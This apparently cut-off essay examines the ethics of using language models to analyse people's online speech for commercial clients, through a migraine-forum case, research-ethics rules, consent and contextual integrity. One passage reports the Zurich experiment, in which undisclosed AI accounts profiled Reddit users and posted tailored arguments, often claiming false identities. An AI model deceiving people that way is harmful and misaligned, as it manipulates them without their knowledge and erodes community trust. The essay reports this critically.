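# Whose interests an AI serves when it analyzes people's speech for someone else

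## What happens when an AI analyzes people's speech for a client?

Social listening is the systematic collection and analysis of online conversations, usually for a business. Consumer brands, drug makers, banks and public agencies use it to find out what people complain about, what they want and how they compare products. They analyze ordinary speech from forum threads, product reviews, social media posts and any support chats or recorded calls they hold. For a long time, analysts could count mentions of a brand but had time to read only a sample of the posts. A language model can go through every post at low cost. Clio, a system that Anthropic built to summarize and group chatbot conversations, processes each conversation for well under a cent.

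The people who wrote the words usually did not order the analysis and will not see the result, and many do not know it is happening. It is an open question what the firm that runs the model owes them, and whether the model itself should treat them as more than a source of data. The answers depend a good deal on who is involved and what happens to their posts.

### The parties

In an invented but ordinary case, a drug maker wants to know why people stop taking its migraine drug. It pays an analytics firm, which uses an AI model to analyze 40,000 posts by 6,000 members of a migraine forum.

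The 6,000 members are the *speakers*, the people whose words the model analyzes. The company that runs the forum is the *platform*, and the drug maker is the *client*. The analytics firm is the *deployer*, which sets up the model, gives it the posts and writes its instructions. The *developer* is the AI company that trained the model and set its general rules of behavior. It may never learn that this project exists.

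The drug maker pays the firm and tells it what to find out. The firm pays the developer to use the model and turns the client's question into instructions. The developer has already decided, through training and terms of use, some of what the model will refuse to do for anyone. The platform gets a share of the money only if the firm licensed the posts instead of copying them from the web. The speakers, here the forum's members, receive no payment and give no instructions. In agency theory, a *principal* is a party that an agent acts for and takes instructions from, so the speakers are not the model's principals, and the model receives their posts only as data. The speakers are still more involved than bystanders, because the sale could not go through without them.

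Real arrangements are often more complicated. A bank that runs a model over its own support chats is platform, deployer and client at once. Other arrangements involve more companies. Reddit, a discussion site made up of topical communities called subreddits, licenses its content to analytics companies, which sell analysis to their own clients. Meltwater (2026), one such company, announced in February that it had joined Reddit's Official Data Partner program and would keep its access to the site's enterprise data feeds. On its product page, Meltwater advertises coverage of public posts and comments from more than 100,000 communities. On its page *Reddit*, Meltwater's competitor Brandwatch advertises near-real-time coverage of every public, safe-for-work subreddit and an archive that goes back to 2011. Someone who asked for advice on Reddit fifteen years ago may therefore be a speaker in a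 study that a client orders this week from a firm the speaker has never heard of.

### From posts to a decision

Drug makers already run studies much like the invented one. *Artificial intelligence–enabled social media listening to inform early patient-focused drug development* (2024), by employees of the German drug maker Merck KGaA and its US business EMD Serono, describes a workflow and tests it on posts about esophageal cancer and head and neck cancers. The paper also cites a review of 77 documented uses of AI in social listening, in which the median study covered 42,594 posts and the largest more than 700,000. By that measure, the migraine project is of ordinary size.

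People choose the research question before the model sees any posts. In the Merck KGaA studies, human experts wanted to know what patients expect from treatment and which symptoms they find hardest to bear. They also set the rules for including or excluding posts, and these choices affect what counts as a finding. If the drug maker asks why people stop taking its drug, a complaint about price is a finding, but a long post about losing friends to migraine is treated as irrelevant, even if that loss was all its author cared about.

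The next step is collection. The Merck KGaA researchers took posts in all languages from forums, blogs and X in seven countries, and had the non-English ones translated into English. The posts then have to be filtered, because most of what people write on any platform is irrelevant to the client's question. The researchers' model classified each post as patient, caregiver or irrelevant, then human experts checked the output and used the errors to retrain the model. A high proportion of irrelevant posts remained, even among those the model had classified with high confidence.

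The next step is to label each remaining post. The Merck KGaA researchers did this in ATLAS.ti, a program in which analysts attach themes to passages of text; a current language model can do it alone. On the migraine forum, the labels might be "stopped after two months", "nausea" and "insurer refused". Labeling was difficult in the cancer studies because patients seldom named the exact chemotherapy they were on. When a post mentioned several treatments, the researchers had trouble matching complaints to treatments. They also often could not tell a side effect from a symptom of the cancer. A migraine study would have the same problem, since nausea is both a common symptom of migraine and a common side effect of drugs.

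There is no clear line between labeling what a speaker wrote and inferring what they did not. A model may estimate a speaker's mood, age, sex, severity of illness or likelihood of trying the drug again at a lower price. Even deciding that a post comes from a patient rather than the patient's husband is an inference, and one that nearly every health study has to make. Still, "this member is frightened and would respond to reassurance" is a different kind of statement from "this member reports nausea," and it is more useful to a marketing department.

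The model then groups similar posts and counts them, which is easier than counting the people who wrote them. The Merck KGaA researchers found it difficult to work out how many patients had a given symptom because the same people posted repeatedly. The invented forum has fewer than seven posts per member on average, but on most forums a small group of members writes much of the text, so a theme that appears in a tenth of the posts could come from a few dozen people.

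The next step is a summary, usually an *aggregate report*, which describes groups of speakers without naming or quoting any of them. It might show that people quit the drug because of side effects in the first three months and because of cost later. The client then acts, and this is the only step whose effects a speaker is likely to feel. The drug maker could change the starting dose, write better advice on nausea, or set up a discount program. It could also design advertisements for people who are thinking of quitting, or coach its sales staff to dismiss the complaints when doctors raise them. The same finding supports all of these actions, and nothing in the earlier steps determines which the client will choose.

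### Forums, reviews and support chats

How much this should trouble a speaker depends partly on where the words came from. Three sources differ in the writer's intended audience, how much privacy the writer could expect, and how much harm the content could do if the wrong people got it.

| Source | Intended audience | Expected privacy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient forum | Other people with the same condition | Partial: often open to any visitor, but members use pseudonyms and write for each other | High: symptoms, drugs, mood, work, family |
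| Public review | Strangers who may buy, and the seller | Little | Usually low; high for a clinic or a debt adviser |
| Private support chat | One company, about one problem | High toward outsiders, lower toward the company itself | Mixed: addresses and payments, sometimes debts or illness |

Reviews are the easy case because someone who reviews a blender would generally be glad if the manufacturer read the review. A model that reads ten thousand reviews for the manufacturer is doing what the reviewers hoped someone would do.

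Of the other two sources, the public forum is the one whose analysis can surprise speakers more, even though the support chats are private. Customers wrote the chats to the company that analyzes them, and few would object if it used them to fix the fault they complained about. They might well object if it sold the analysis or used it to work out which customers would accept a price rise, and they had little choice about writing if they wanted the refund. Anyone may be able to read the migraine forum, but a member who describes giving up the drug is talking to people who face the same decision, and probably isn't thinking of the drug's manufacturer as a reader.

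Large platforms host commercial conversations alongside other kinds. Reddit (2026) told investors in April that around 40% of conversations on the site are commercial, meaning that people in them discuss products, services and purchases. Most conversations are about other things, and in July chief executive Steve Huffman listed health and careers among the matters people bring to the site, according to the transcript from Reddit (2026).

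### Reddit Insights

In June 2025 Reddit began to sell this kind of analysis itself. At the Cannes Lions advertising festival it announced Reddit Insights, a social listening tool that draws on the more than 22 billion posts and comments then on the site. According to Axios' *Reddit releases new "Community Intelligence" ad tools* (2025), a marketer who looks up a brand or a topic gets summaries of conversations, links to specific posts and a list of the most relevant subreddits. A client can therefore follow the links from a summary to the individual who wrote a comment. Reddit's staff had previously compiled such findings by hand for advertisers, and the new tool let clients get them directly.

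Publicis, an advertising group, was the only company to test Reddit Insights before the launch, and used it on behalf of clients that included The Hershey Company and Comcast. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the agency used it to check advertising ideas against real conversations, study how people see its clients' competitors, look for needs that no product yet meets, and follow sentiment about a brand over time. Reddit is thus both the platform and the deployer, and the agency acts as an intermediary between Reddit and the companies that want the answers.

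Two anecdotes from Reddit's *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings* (2025) suggest what clients value. Huffman told investors that during a demonstration one advertiser found an idea for a Super Bowl commercial, and another discovered a segment of customers it had not known about. The second discovery is an opportunity for the client, though the people in that segment presumably did not know that they formed one.

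It is unclear what has become of the tool since. In July 2025 Reddit still described it as an early-stage product for agencies. Its executives did not name it in their prepared remarks to investors in April or July 2026. Axios' *Reddit expands "community intelligence" ad strategy* does not mention it either, though it covers Reddit's June 2026 additions to the same product line, including the general release of ads that display users' own comments. Whether or not the tool ever left its trial phase, advertisers planning a campaign on Reddit can now get machine summaries of what a community talks about. In October Reddit added a campaign planner to its advertising software, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit adds AI-powered ad guidance tools*, reported that it summarizes the dominant themes in the subreddits an advertiser wants to reach. A month later Csutoras (2026), in *What Reddit Reviews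 Reveals About Your Products*, recommended Reddit Reviews to marketers as a way to spot recurring complaints and comparisons with competitors, and advised them to check the source comments for context before making decisions.

Reddit's accounts show that these tools serve advertisers, who provided $762 million of the $805 million the company took in during the second quarter of 2026. Users don't pay for the summaries, but Reddit still has reasons to look after them, because without them there would be nothing to summarize or to advertise beside.

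### What the speakers could gain and lose

Analysis can also help the people whose speech is analyzed. Members of a migraine forum want drugs that work and that they can tolerate, and a manufacturer that learns why people give up on its product is better placed to make one. Most members will never write to the company or sit on a patient panel, but a model that reads the forum can include their complaints without any effort from them. The Merck KGaA researchers argue that this kind of listening reaches more places and more varied patients than interviews do, and could bring in minority groups that clinical trials often leave out. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as one way to gather patients' views. The researchers are drug company staff describing their own method, which is a reason for some caution, but they concede that older patients and people with low literacy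 may be underrepresented online, and that interviews remain the gold standard. The benefit therefore goes more to patients who resemble the ones who post.

But a speaker could lose four things. The first is privacy. A member who has told the forum about missed workdays and a second prescription has an interest in keeping that from an employer or an insurer, and the post can leak from each additional firm that receives a copy. The same researchers write that social listening can gather patients' views without compromising personally identifiable information, but their article doesn't test that claim.

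A client can use the analysis to manipulate people without knowing their names. Suppose it finds that members who stay on the drug do so mainly because they fear the attacks will come back. The drug maker can then build a campaign on that fear and aim it at people who would be better off stopping. Every member of the forum is exposed to the campaign, including those who never posted.

The analysis may also misrepresent what a speaker said. If the model files "it did nothing for me and it cost a fortune" only under cost, the drug maker learns about the price but not that the drug didn't work for this person. A forum member never sees the report, so they can't correct it the way a patient can correct an interviewer. People may also post about bad experiences more often than good ones, which would skew the results.

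Last, the analysis can harm the forum itself. People describe side effects, despair and quarrels with their doctors there because they believe they are among others who have been through the same. Once members suspect that a manufacturer is studying the threads, some will write less and others will move to closed groups, so newly diagnosed people will find less advice there. This can happen without any single study causing it, and a client who wants one report has little reason to consider this harm.

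Any better drugs would come years later and benefit everyone with migraine, whether or not they ever posted, but the risk of exposure falls on the members whose posts revealed too much. The client's interests match the speakers' as long as it responds to people quitting a drug by developing a better one, but diverge when it is cheaper to talk them out of quitting.

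## Does research ethics protect the people analyzed?

Medical experiments had the same imbalance long before social listening did. Patients took the risks, and the benefits often went to other people. University researchers who read forums today must, at least in principle, follow rules that came out of that history. An analytics firm usually doesn't have to, even if it runs the same model on the same posts.

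### Three principles on a migraine forum

In the United States, these rules are based largely on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. The report, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and attaches a practical requirement to each.

Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who can't. In practice it requires informed consent, which depends on information, comprehension and voluntariness. The migraine forum's members can't consent because nobody tells them about the project. The commission let researchers withhold information if the study truly required it, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was a plan to debrief people afterwards where appropriate. But it warned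 researchers not to confuse studies that disclosure would ruin with those where it would merely be inconvenient. For the migraine project, disclosure would mostly be inconvenient, because the 40,000 posts already exist and a notice on the forum can't change them. It could change what members write next month, so a firm that monitors the forum continuously has a better argument for secrecy than one that analyzes an archive once, though it also watches people more closely.

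The commission defined beneficence as an obligation to avoid harm and to maximize benefits while minimizing possible harms. Researchers have to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and look for a less risky way to get the same answer. The analytics firm could delete usernames before running the model, leave out threads unrelated to the drug, or survey volunteers instead. The benefits are harder to estimate because they depend on what the drug maker does with the report. The commission counted knowledge gained by society as a benefit, but a finding that a company keeps to itself adds little to that knowledge.

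Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission noted that in the 19th and early 20th centuries, poor ward patients served as research subjects while private patients got most of the improved care. It told researchers not to pick people simply because they were easily available, but forums attract researchers largely for that reason. In the drug maker's defense, it is studying people with migraine to sell a migraine drug, so the group that carries the burden could also benefit. A member whose insurer refused to pay is less likely to benefit, because they still can't afford the drug that their post helps the company improve.

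### How public posts escape review

The Belmont Report is a statement of principles. The regulation that researchers have to follow is the Common Rule, which covers research that US federal agencies conduct or support. Under the rule, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) reviews the ethics of proposed research on human subjects. The government revised the rule in 2017 and amended it twice in 2018. A further rule in October 2024 made no substantive amendments, according to the Federal Register (2024).

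The rule protects forum members only if they count as human subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction. A living individual also counts if the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information about them.

Reading a forum involves no interaction, so the Common Rule would cover the migraine posts only if they were both private and identifiable. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public. The regulation's example is a medical record. A member who lists symptoms, drugs and doses on an open forum may be posting much of what is in their medical record, but a board would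 probably conclude that the post isn't private because any visitor can read it. A section that requires a login is a harder case. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows or can readily find out whose it is, and how far a pseudonym prevents that depends on what current models can infer. The rule also exempts secondary research, which reuses material produced for another purpose, when the information is publicly available.

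This definition is hard to apply to some uses of a language model. If the firm's model infers from a member's posts that they are depressed, the firm has generated information that the member never wrote. A board could still say that an inference from public posts is not private information, and the text of the rule doesn't settle the matter. The phrase "about whom" also covers people other than those who post. A member who describes a husband's impatience with the attacks puts him in the dataset, though he never chose to post anything.

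Ethics boards review few studies that analyze people's speech. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* (Ford, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 48 papers on mental health and social media. Nine had approval from an ethics committee, and two more used a dataset that already had it.

### What the guidelines add

Professional guidelines are more demanding than the regulation. In an older edition quoted by Ford and colleagues, the Association of Internet Researchers noted that people may post in public and still have strong expectations of privacy. It asked researchers to consider whether the connection between online data and a physical person could lead to psychological, economic or physical harm. Someone can lose a job over a post about missed workdays whether or not the post meets the legal definition of private information, so the association's question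 is more useful for the migraine project than the one a US board has to answer.

Ford and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and reports to find out what researchers in health text mining consider acceptable. Of these, 36 were academic papers, seven were reports published outside journals and four were studies that asked social media users for their views. The experts generally accepted analyzing public posts without consent as long as users stayed anonymous, except for vulnerable groups and sensitive issues, which are common in health research.

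Users in the four studies mostly supported research for the greater good but were less willing to help someone make money, and one report found that people disliked the idea of others profiting from their posts. The evidence on users' views is thin, since the four studies had 232 participants in all, and only one, with 26 participants, concerned a patient forum. Ford and colleagues recommended that researchers make clear when their main goal is public benefit, and that they consult people from the group under study about possible harms before starting. The review drew on one guideline from the market research industry but excluded research for commercial companies, such as social listening, so beyond a preference for public benefit it offers little advice for people who analyze posts for private gain.

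### Trespass on PatientsLikeMe

Researchers have also ignored the guidelines. PatientsLikeMe runs an online network where people record their illnesses and treatments. Two of its employees, Chiauzzi and Wicks, wrote in *Digital Trespass* (2019) that the company had encountered violations by outside researchers about once or twice a year for twelve years, and described four of them.

In 2009, staff at Nielsen, a market research company, opened an unauthorized account and used scraping software to copy about 5% of the discussions on the mood disorder forum for an undisclosed client. No ethics board saw the project because it counted as market research. Around 2014, computer scientists at a European university were developing an algorithm to help people share health information more safely. To illustrate it, they published a member's exact words about being diagnosed with HIV. Researchers at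 a European university also had 20 students open accounts and enter invented medical data to see whether people read terms of use. A group at an Asian university collected data on more than 5,000 users, opening new accounts whenever the company closed the old ones. They were training a neural network to judge whether what a patient called a side effect was really a symptom, which the Merck KGaA researchers also had trouble doing.

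Ethics approval did not show which of these projects were conducted ethically. The only project with approval was the study with invented patients, which put false data into a resource that patients and doctors use to make decisions. The three academic groups did at least answer to bodies that could act on complaints. PatientsLikeMe complained to journals, an ethics committee and a conference, and won two partial retractions and one full one. Nielsen had published nothing to retract. PatientsLikeMe sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and when the *Wall Street Journal* later reported the story, a Nielsen representative said the company had stopped the practice.

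About 200 members closed their accounts after PatientsLikeMe told all its members about the scraping. This supports the worry that analysis can drive people away from a forum, but they left because the company told them, and they would probably have stayed if it had said nothing. Chiauzzi and Wicks acknowledge a conflict of interest. Their employer, PatientsLikeMe, earned money from research partnerships, so scrapers were taking for free what others paid for. The company's interests matched the members' in these four cases, but might not have if Nielsen had offered to pay.

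### Four studies from 2026

Researchers who use current language models must decide whether to send strangers' posts to a model on another company's servers, a decision the older guidelines hardly address. Four 2026 studies of online forums relied on something other than the speakers' consent. He (2026), in *Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, studied discussions of AI on a Chinese lymphoma forum. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, compared what teenagers and parents write on Reddit about AI companions. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, collected families' accounts of scams against older relatives from Reddit and the Chinese site Baidu Tieba. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined how people on cybercrime forums use AI.

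| Speakers | Grounds for going ahead | Where the model ran | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma patients and caregivers | The forum's terms permit research use | Amazon's cloud | Translated and paraphrased |
| Teenagers and parents | Asking was impracticable and would have meant contacting minors about sensitive posts | OpenAI's servers | Paraphrased |
| Relatives of scam victims | The posts are public, and the researchers did not try to identify anyone | Outside companies' servers, after masking | Short verbatim extracts from Reddit, translations from Tieba |
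| Cybercrime forum users | A criminology guideline allows it for research on collective behavior in public communities | The researchers' own server | Altered |

The lymphoma study has the weakest grounds. It treats accepting the forum's terms as consent, which is doubtful, and it also relies on a Chinese exemption for public, de-identified data that involves no sensitive personal information. Threads about people's cancer seem very unlikely to qualify. The published results contain no identifiers, but the model received the raw threads and text extracted from members' screenshots, and members of this forum post screenshots of their medical reports.

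Berkane and colleagues had IRB approval, and they give a better reason for not asking for consent. A message from an unknown researcher to a teenager who has written about suicidal thoughts could do more harm than the study. Almost everyone will soon be able to give their other reason, that seeking consent was impracticable at this scale. Labeling all 1,628 posts cost them $9.46, and when analysis is that cheap, asking permission will nearly always look impracticable. They decided not to release the posts' text or labels because a labeled collection would make it easier to profile individual adolescents. They do plan to release the post IDs so that others can check their work, but anyone who uses the IDs to retrieve the posts will know what those posts have in common.

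Wang and colleagues protected the people who wrote the posts better from AI companies than from the paper's readers. They masked names, phone numbers and links before the posts reached any outside model, though a family's account of how a grandfather lost his savings may be recognizable without those details. They then printed extracts from Reddit word for word, and a search engine can sometimes trace such extracts to the person who posted them.

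The people on the cybercrime forums arguably received the most careful treatment, since exposure could bring them legal trouble. Hughes and colleagues had ethics approval, did not name the forums and processed all the data on a secure server they controlled. They used a small open model that took four days to sort the threads. About 80% of the threads it picked out were relevant, but it got the finer labels wrong almost every time. OpenAI's model did much better with the teenagers' posts, although the tasks differed too much to show how much local processing reduces accuracy. An analytics firm could also run a model locally without contacting any of the speakers.

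### Observing people and intervening on them

These four studies only used what people had written. A University of Zurich team also used AI accounts to reply to people on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed the accounts' comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. For some comments, other models first inferred a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history, to tailor the reply to that person. The system wrote sixteen candidate replies for each post, and a model chose one. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as a profession.

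The researchers told the subreddit's moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users in late April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The principal investigator received a formal warning.

The experiment involved both observation and intervention. Inferring a user's age and politics from old posts is observation, much like the work a marketing analyst might order, while posting a tailored argument is intervention. The US definition treats the two very differently, because communicating with a person for research makes them a human subject, however public the forum is. A board that saw only the profiling might have called it analysis of public data, but the users had reason to object to it largely because it was used to tailor arguments to them.

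The intervention also affected people who never encountered any of the accounts. r/ChangeMyView works only if members believe they are arguing with people who mean what they write, and now any member can wonder who wrote the last reply. Individual consent can't fix this, because the harm extends to members who took no part. The Belmont commission recognized that research can affect special groups and society at large, but it gave special weight to the immediate subject. Under the Common Rule, review boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

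A community could perhaps give or refuse permission as a group. Chiauzzi and Wicks report that the Association of Internet Researchers recommends getting consent from either a community's participants or its owners. Group consent is futile, according to one paper that Ford and colleagues reviewed, because nobody can speak for all cancer survivors. Asking a single forum is easier because it has moderators, and the Zurich team could have asked them before it started. If the company that owns the migraine forum licenses the posts to the analytics firm, it is selling its permission, so moderators who get no share of the price would be better people to ask.

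### Does any of this bind a marketer?

Research ethics rules give the people analyzed very little protection. A drug maker that pays for its own market study is outside the Common Rule because no federal agency conducts or supports the work. Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* lists four kinds of activity that the revised rule does not count as research: certain scholarly and journalistic work, public health surveillance, criminal justice investigations and national security operations. Marketing is not on the list, but it may still fall outside the rule's general definition of research, which is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company's study of why patients stop taking its drug fits that definition better if the company plans to publish the findings than if it keeps them private.

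Market researchers also have codes. The Market Research Association, a US trade body, told its members to protect the rights of respondents, including the right to refuse to take part. People who don't know about a study can't refuse, so this rule, written for surveys, does little for people posting on a forum. ESOMAR, an international association, wrote a guideline for social media, and the version that Ford and colleagues quote is in places stricter than the practice of the 2026 studies. Under this guideline, researchers should not copy content from private areas, even with the site owner's permission, unless they tell all users and give them a way to opt out. Before quoting a public comment, they must check whether a search would reveal who wrote it. If it would, they must make reasonable efforts to get permission or disguise the wording. Nielsen's scraping would have broken the rule on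 private areas, and the verbatim Reddit extracts in the scam study might break the rule on quoting.

A trade association's code binds only the firms that accept it, and a drug maker's own data team or a platform that sells summaries does not have to belong to one. If there is no published paper or review board, speakers are also unlikely to learn that anyone broke the code.

One response is that identical analysis should carry identical duties, whoever pays for it. Suppose a university and the analytics firm run the same model with the same instructions on the same 40,000 posts. A leak would hurt a member equally in either case, and the Belmont principles don't make a person's claim to respect depend on who employs the investigator.

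Holding firms to the same standards as universities would put little burden on a blender manufacturer that reads its reviews. A university studying those reviews would get little scrutiny, because the content is harmless and reviewers want manufacturers to read it. Universities do accept stricter rules in return for public money, which explains why the government attached conditions to its grants. But that is no reason for a forum member to have a weaker claim against a firm that takes no grants.

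Who pays for an analysis can still matter, because the same analysis may serve different ends. A university that publishes its findings adds to what patients and doctors know, while a drug maker may use them only to sell its products. If a study's benefits have to justify its risks, the commercial version needs a stronger justification, which also fits what users told researchers about profit. But a nonprofit's study isn't always easier to justify than a company's. A university ran the r/ChangeMyView experiment, and a drug maker that learns about nausea from a forum might correct its dosing. How investigators intend to use the results is a better guide to whether a study is justified than the kind of organization they work for.

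Holding the industry to the same duties as academic researchers would add little burden, since those researchers seldom ask for consent themselves. In the better studies, researchers remove names, paraphrase quotations, restrict access to the data and explain why they did not ask for consent. A commercial firm could do the same. Reddit Insights does not meet that standard because it links its summaries to specific posts. The links let a client check a summary against what someone wrote, which is harder with a paraphrase, but a firm could keep them for its own quality checks and leave them out of what it delivers.

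Even with equal duties, there may be nobody to review what happens after the report. The Zurich team profiled people and tried to persuade them in one project, so one institution could be held accountable for both. In the migraine case, the analytics firm would report the members' fear of another attack. If an advertising agency then wrote a campaign that plays on that fear, the firm could truthfully say that it had only read public posts, and the agency that it had never studied anyone.

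## Does posting online count as consent?

The analytics firm's excuse, that it had only read public posts, is valid only if people who post in public have agreed to be analyzed. Companies also point to the terms of use that every member accepted when opening an account. In both cases, a company later treats something people did for their own reasons, such as asking strangers about a drug, as permission for a project they had never heard of.

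### What platform terms leave out

Consent can make acceptable what would otherwise be wrong, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate. For it to do so, the person must understand what they are agreeing to and choose freely, as the Belmont Report requires. They must also know the specific purpose and be able to change their mind later. Whether a company has a legal basis for using the posts is a separate question.

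Platform terms do a poor job of informing people because hardly anyone reads them. Twitter's privacy policy had mentioned academic research since the fall of 2014, but in a July 2016 online survey of 268 people with public Twitter accounts, 61% said they had not known that researchers sometimes study tweets. Among those who thought researchers could not use a tweet without permission, almost a quarter believed that Twitter's terms forbade it.

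Clearer terms would help only a little. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that relying on consent assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree, and that better privacy policies cannot fix this flaw. Someone who joined the migraine forum in 2015 could not have known that a model would one day estimate their mood from their posts.

Terms also tend to cover "research" or "business purposes" in general, but people's willingness depends on the project. One woman interviewed for *Understanding Public Attitudes Toward Researchers Using Social Media* (Golder, Scantlebury and Christmas, 2019) said she might be fine with one topic and not another, and called a clause that general unfair. A member who agrees to a study on making the forum easier to use hasn't agreed to one that predicts who will stop taking a drug.

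It is harder to judge whether people consent freely. Some health forums make people agree to research use when they register, and Lobban (2025), in *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health*, argues that this consent is invalid because nobody can use the forum without giving it. A company could reply that nobody has to join, which is reasonable for a site for blender reviews but not for a patient forum, which may be the only place where someone can talk to others with the same illness. Forums can also operate without this requirement. Kooth, an online mental health service, lets people refuse research and still use its forum.

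Terms of service fail most plainly as consent when a member wants to withdraw. Members can usually delete a post from a forum, but this does not remove a copy that an analytics firm has already downloaded. In the Twitter survey, 64% of respondents were uncomfortable with researchers using a tweet they had since deleted. If the firm has already delivered its report, a member who objects can at best keep their posts out of the next one.

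### The case for reading without asking

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that the analysis needs no consent. Anyone may read a public forum, remember what they read and tell other people. A doctor may read the migraine threads to learn why patients quit a drug, a journalist may write about them, and an employee of the drug maker may browse them in their spare time, all without asking permission. A model that reads 40,000 posts does the same thing faster, and it is hard to say after how many posts this should stop being allowed.

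A general duty to ask for consent would also protect people who don't deserve it. If authors could veto any analysis of what they publish, a company could block research on its advertising, and a politician could block research on old speeches. Leaving people unquoted doesn't always show respect, either. Zimmer (2018), who writes on the ethics of internet research, warned that a rule against ever quoting tweets could be paternalistic because it would ignore the care people put into public statements and their authorship of them.

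To get consent, the firm would also have to contact 6,000 people, many of whom have left the forum, and those who answered might differ from those who did not. Some participants in the study by Golder and colleagues called the logistics of consent an "utter nightmare" and thought direct messages would be intrusive. But if nobody read posts without asking, some side effects could go unnoticed. None of the 27 people who took part in interviews or a focus group in the study had ever reported a side effect to a regulator, though some had mentioned one on social media.

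A weaker argument is that people who use free services implicitly accept data mining in return. Eysenbach (2025) reports this view in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* and suggests that users may already expect less privacy now that AI bots scour the internet. But expecting a practice is different from agreeing to it. If expectation were enough, companies could make any practice acceptable by continuing it until everyone was used to it.

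The better arguments show that speakers can't demand that nobody read their posts, but not that a reader may do anything with them. A group of Danish researchers released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames, locations, sexual interests and answers to personal questions. Zimmer (2018) recounts in *New article* that the group's leader, Emil Kirkegaard, answered critics by saying that the data was already public. Yet a single file on 70,000 people lets strangers do things that nobody could do by looking at one profile. Similarly, the employee who browses the migraine forum on a Sunday will forget most of it and could not compare 6,000 members over several years.

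### Contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) gives the best-known account of why people can have a privacy interest in things they do in public. It ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. On this view, people can share information without losing privacy, as when patients tell doctors about their symptoms or tenants tell landlords about their finances. A flow of information can also be proper without anyone's explicit consent.

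According to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, judging a flow of information requires specifying its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves. These terms are called the transmission principle, and consent is only one of many possible terms. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply the theory to language models, argues that all five must be stated and criticizes work that considers only consent or only sensitive types of information.

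One of Nissenbaum's examples is a video camera in a public place. People in a street can see who is looking at them, but they cannot see who is watching through a camera. The camera changes the terms on which they are observed, even though the place is as public as before and, as its defenders say, any passer-by could see the same people. A model that reads a forum makes a similar change, since no member can notice it or ask why it is reading their posts.

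| | Forum post | Public review | Support chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | A member with migraine | A customer | A customer and a support agent |
| Expected recipient | Other people with migraine | Shoppers and the seller | The company's support staff |
| Subject | The member, often family and doctors too | Mostly the product | The customer, sometimes their household |
| Type of information | Symptoms, doses, fears, trouble at work | Opinions and faults | Account details, faults, perhaps debts or illness |
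| Expected terms | Members help each other and can reply | Anyone may use it to judge the product | The company uses it to solve the problem |
| What analysis for a client changes | A drug maker receives the posts, pays for them and gives no reply | Almost nothing, if the maker wants to improve the product | Nothing if the company fixes the fault; the terms if it uses the chat to set prices |

The theory treats a departure from the usual norms as suspect but not necessarily wrong. It compares the new flow of information with the old one by its effect on general moral values and on the purposes of the setting. People use a migraine forum to live better with migraine. A study that leads the drug maker to lower the starting dose serves that purpose, so it might be acceptable even though the posts reach a new recipient. Studying which fears keep people on the drug, for use in advertising, works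 against that purpose. The firm therefore has to ask what the client wants the study for before it can judge the flow.

The approach also helps with inferences. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for one kind of information are still enough for what an analyst infers from it. A member may be content for anyone to read that they missed three shifts this month without being content for a company to hold a record that they are probably depressed.

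In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Diamantis argues that this flexibility would favor companies if courts adopted the theory as a legal standard. Someone has to decide which familiar setting a new practice resembles and what that setting is for, and a rich company that is often in court will argue these points better than an individual can. Diamantis also cites earlier critics who complained that two careful people could apply the theory to the same facts and disagree. In the migraine case, the drug maker would compare the forum to a newspaper's letters page, and the members would compare it to a support group. The drug maker would add that the purpose of any health forum is better treatment, and that its products serve that purpose.

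A theory this open can't settle such a dispute alone, and I would not want it to be the members' only protection. It is still more useful than asking whether a post is public, because the firm has to say who will receive the information and on what terms, and the members can then contest that answer.

### People who appear in someone else's post

Contextual integrity distinguishes the person who shares information from the person it is about, a distinction consent forms usually omit. Writing about another adult doesn't entitle someone to consent for them. Even if every member of the migraine forum agreed to the study, the husband whose impatience one member describes would not have consented, and neither would the doctor another member accuses of ignoring her pain.

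Asking these people for permission would often make things worse. To ask the husband, the firm would have to tell him that his wife writes about him on a forum, which she may have kept from him. His interest in staying out of the dataset conflicts with her interest in keeping her use of the forum private.

A simpler option is for the firm to collect less. Finding out why people stop taking a drug rarely requires facts about a poster's husband. The firm can remove names and places, as Lobban's team did with the posts it studied, and instruct the model not to record details about anyone but the writer. This wouldn't work for every study. Caregivers may be the only people who describe online what a drug does to someone with dementia, so a study of that drug has to include people who never posted. The case for such a study has to rest on what the patients stand to gain and how well the researchers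 hide the patients' identities.

### What people say when researchers ask them

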